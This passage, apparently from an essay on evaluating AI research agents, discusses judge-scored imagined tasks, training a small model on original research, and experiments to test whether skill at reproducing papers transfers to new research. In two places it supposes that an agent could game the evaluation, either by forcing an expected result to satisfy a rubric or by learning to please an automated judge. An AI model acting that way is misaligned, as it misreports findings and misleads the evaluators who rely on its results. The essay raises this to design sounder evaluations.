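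Hughes came closest to testing original research with 20 "imagined" tasks that had no published results. Claude Opus 4.8 created them by altering ten papers, either moving the claim to a new dataset or making a new claim in the same setting. The judge preferred Faraday's work to GPT-5.5's on 19 of the 20 tasks, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

It is much less clear what the judge's marks measured. Hughes cautions that nobody had compared them with human opinions on this kind of task. The judge's usual rubric gives credit for supporting the paper's claim, but an imagined claim may be false. If the rubric kept that item, an agent that correctly found no effect could have scored lower than one that forced the expected result. Faraday also still received its question and claim from someone else.

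Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, directly on original research, using records of other agents' attempts to improve on papers or invent new methods. The model only proposed ideas, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried them out on ten papers not used in training. The median idea scored 41 before training and 106 after, on a scale where 0 matches the paper's method and 100 is the typical size of a strong model's gain or loss.

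Even the untrained model's ideas usually beat the paper, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's skill at implementing them accounted for much of the score. The rise to 106 is still evidence that training can improve the ideas, because the same model implemented all of them. But the training was practice at original research, so the result doesn't show whether practice at reproduction would also help with original research.

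### Experiments that would measure transfer

An obvious first test is to give the same agents both kinds of task and see whether the ones that reproduce well also do good original research. GPT-6 Astra came first in both PaperBenchX and *Into the Unknown*, which is consistent with the skills being related. But it is a strong model in general and would probably also do well on tasks unrelated to research.

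Evaluators can allow for this by measuring general ability separately, for example with tests of reasoning and coding, and calculating a partial correlation. Let x be the reproduction score, y the research score and g general ability:

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

If all three correlations are 0.8, the partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.64) / 0.36, or 0.44, so the apparent link would shrink by a little less than half. With 12 agents, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8. Evaluators would need about 40 agents to have a good chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.44, and different versions of one model should not count as separate agents. If the tests of general ability are imprecise, some of the influence of general ability will also remain in the result and make the link look too strong.

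Scores on both tests must also vary between agents. *Into the Unknown* reports zero valid papers for every agent, so that count cannot correlate with reproduction scores. The share of conditions each agent met would be a better measure.

Evaluators could learn more from the same number of agents by using the same papers for both tasks. They could adapt *FrontierCS 2* so that an agent has to rebuild the deleted method from the paper in one run and beat that method without the paper in a separate run. They would then subtract each agent's average and each paper's average from the scores. If an agent that rebuilds a method unusually well also tends to improve on it unusually well, neither the agent's general ability nor the paper's difficulty can explain the link.

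A training experiment is the strongest test of whether success at reproduction carries over to original research, because the evaluator controls what the agent learns. Several copies of one model would get the same amount of training, each on either reproduction, original research or long programming tasks that involve no research. The trained copies and an untrained one would then attempt new research problems. Experts who don't know which copy did the work should grade it, since a copy trained on a judge's marks may have learned to please that judge.

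The result could be expressed as a ratio:

transfer = gain on research from training on reproduction / gain on research from training on research

On Lu and colleagues' scale, training on research raised the median from 41 to 106, a gain of 65 points. If training on reproduction raised it to 60, the transfer would be 19 / 65, or 29%. If the copy trained on programming reached 55, then 14 of those 19 points would have come from practice at long tasks in general, and 5 from reproduction in particular.

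Inherent could run a smaller version of this experiment without training anything new. It would give *Into the Unknown*'s 15 problems to Faraday and to the untrained Qwen3.6-27B, let both use the same coding tool, and compare how many of the scientists' conditions each met.
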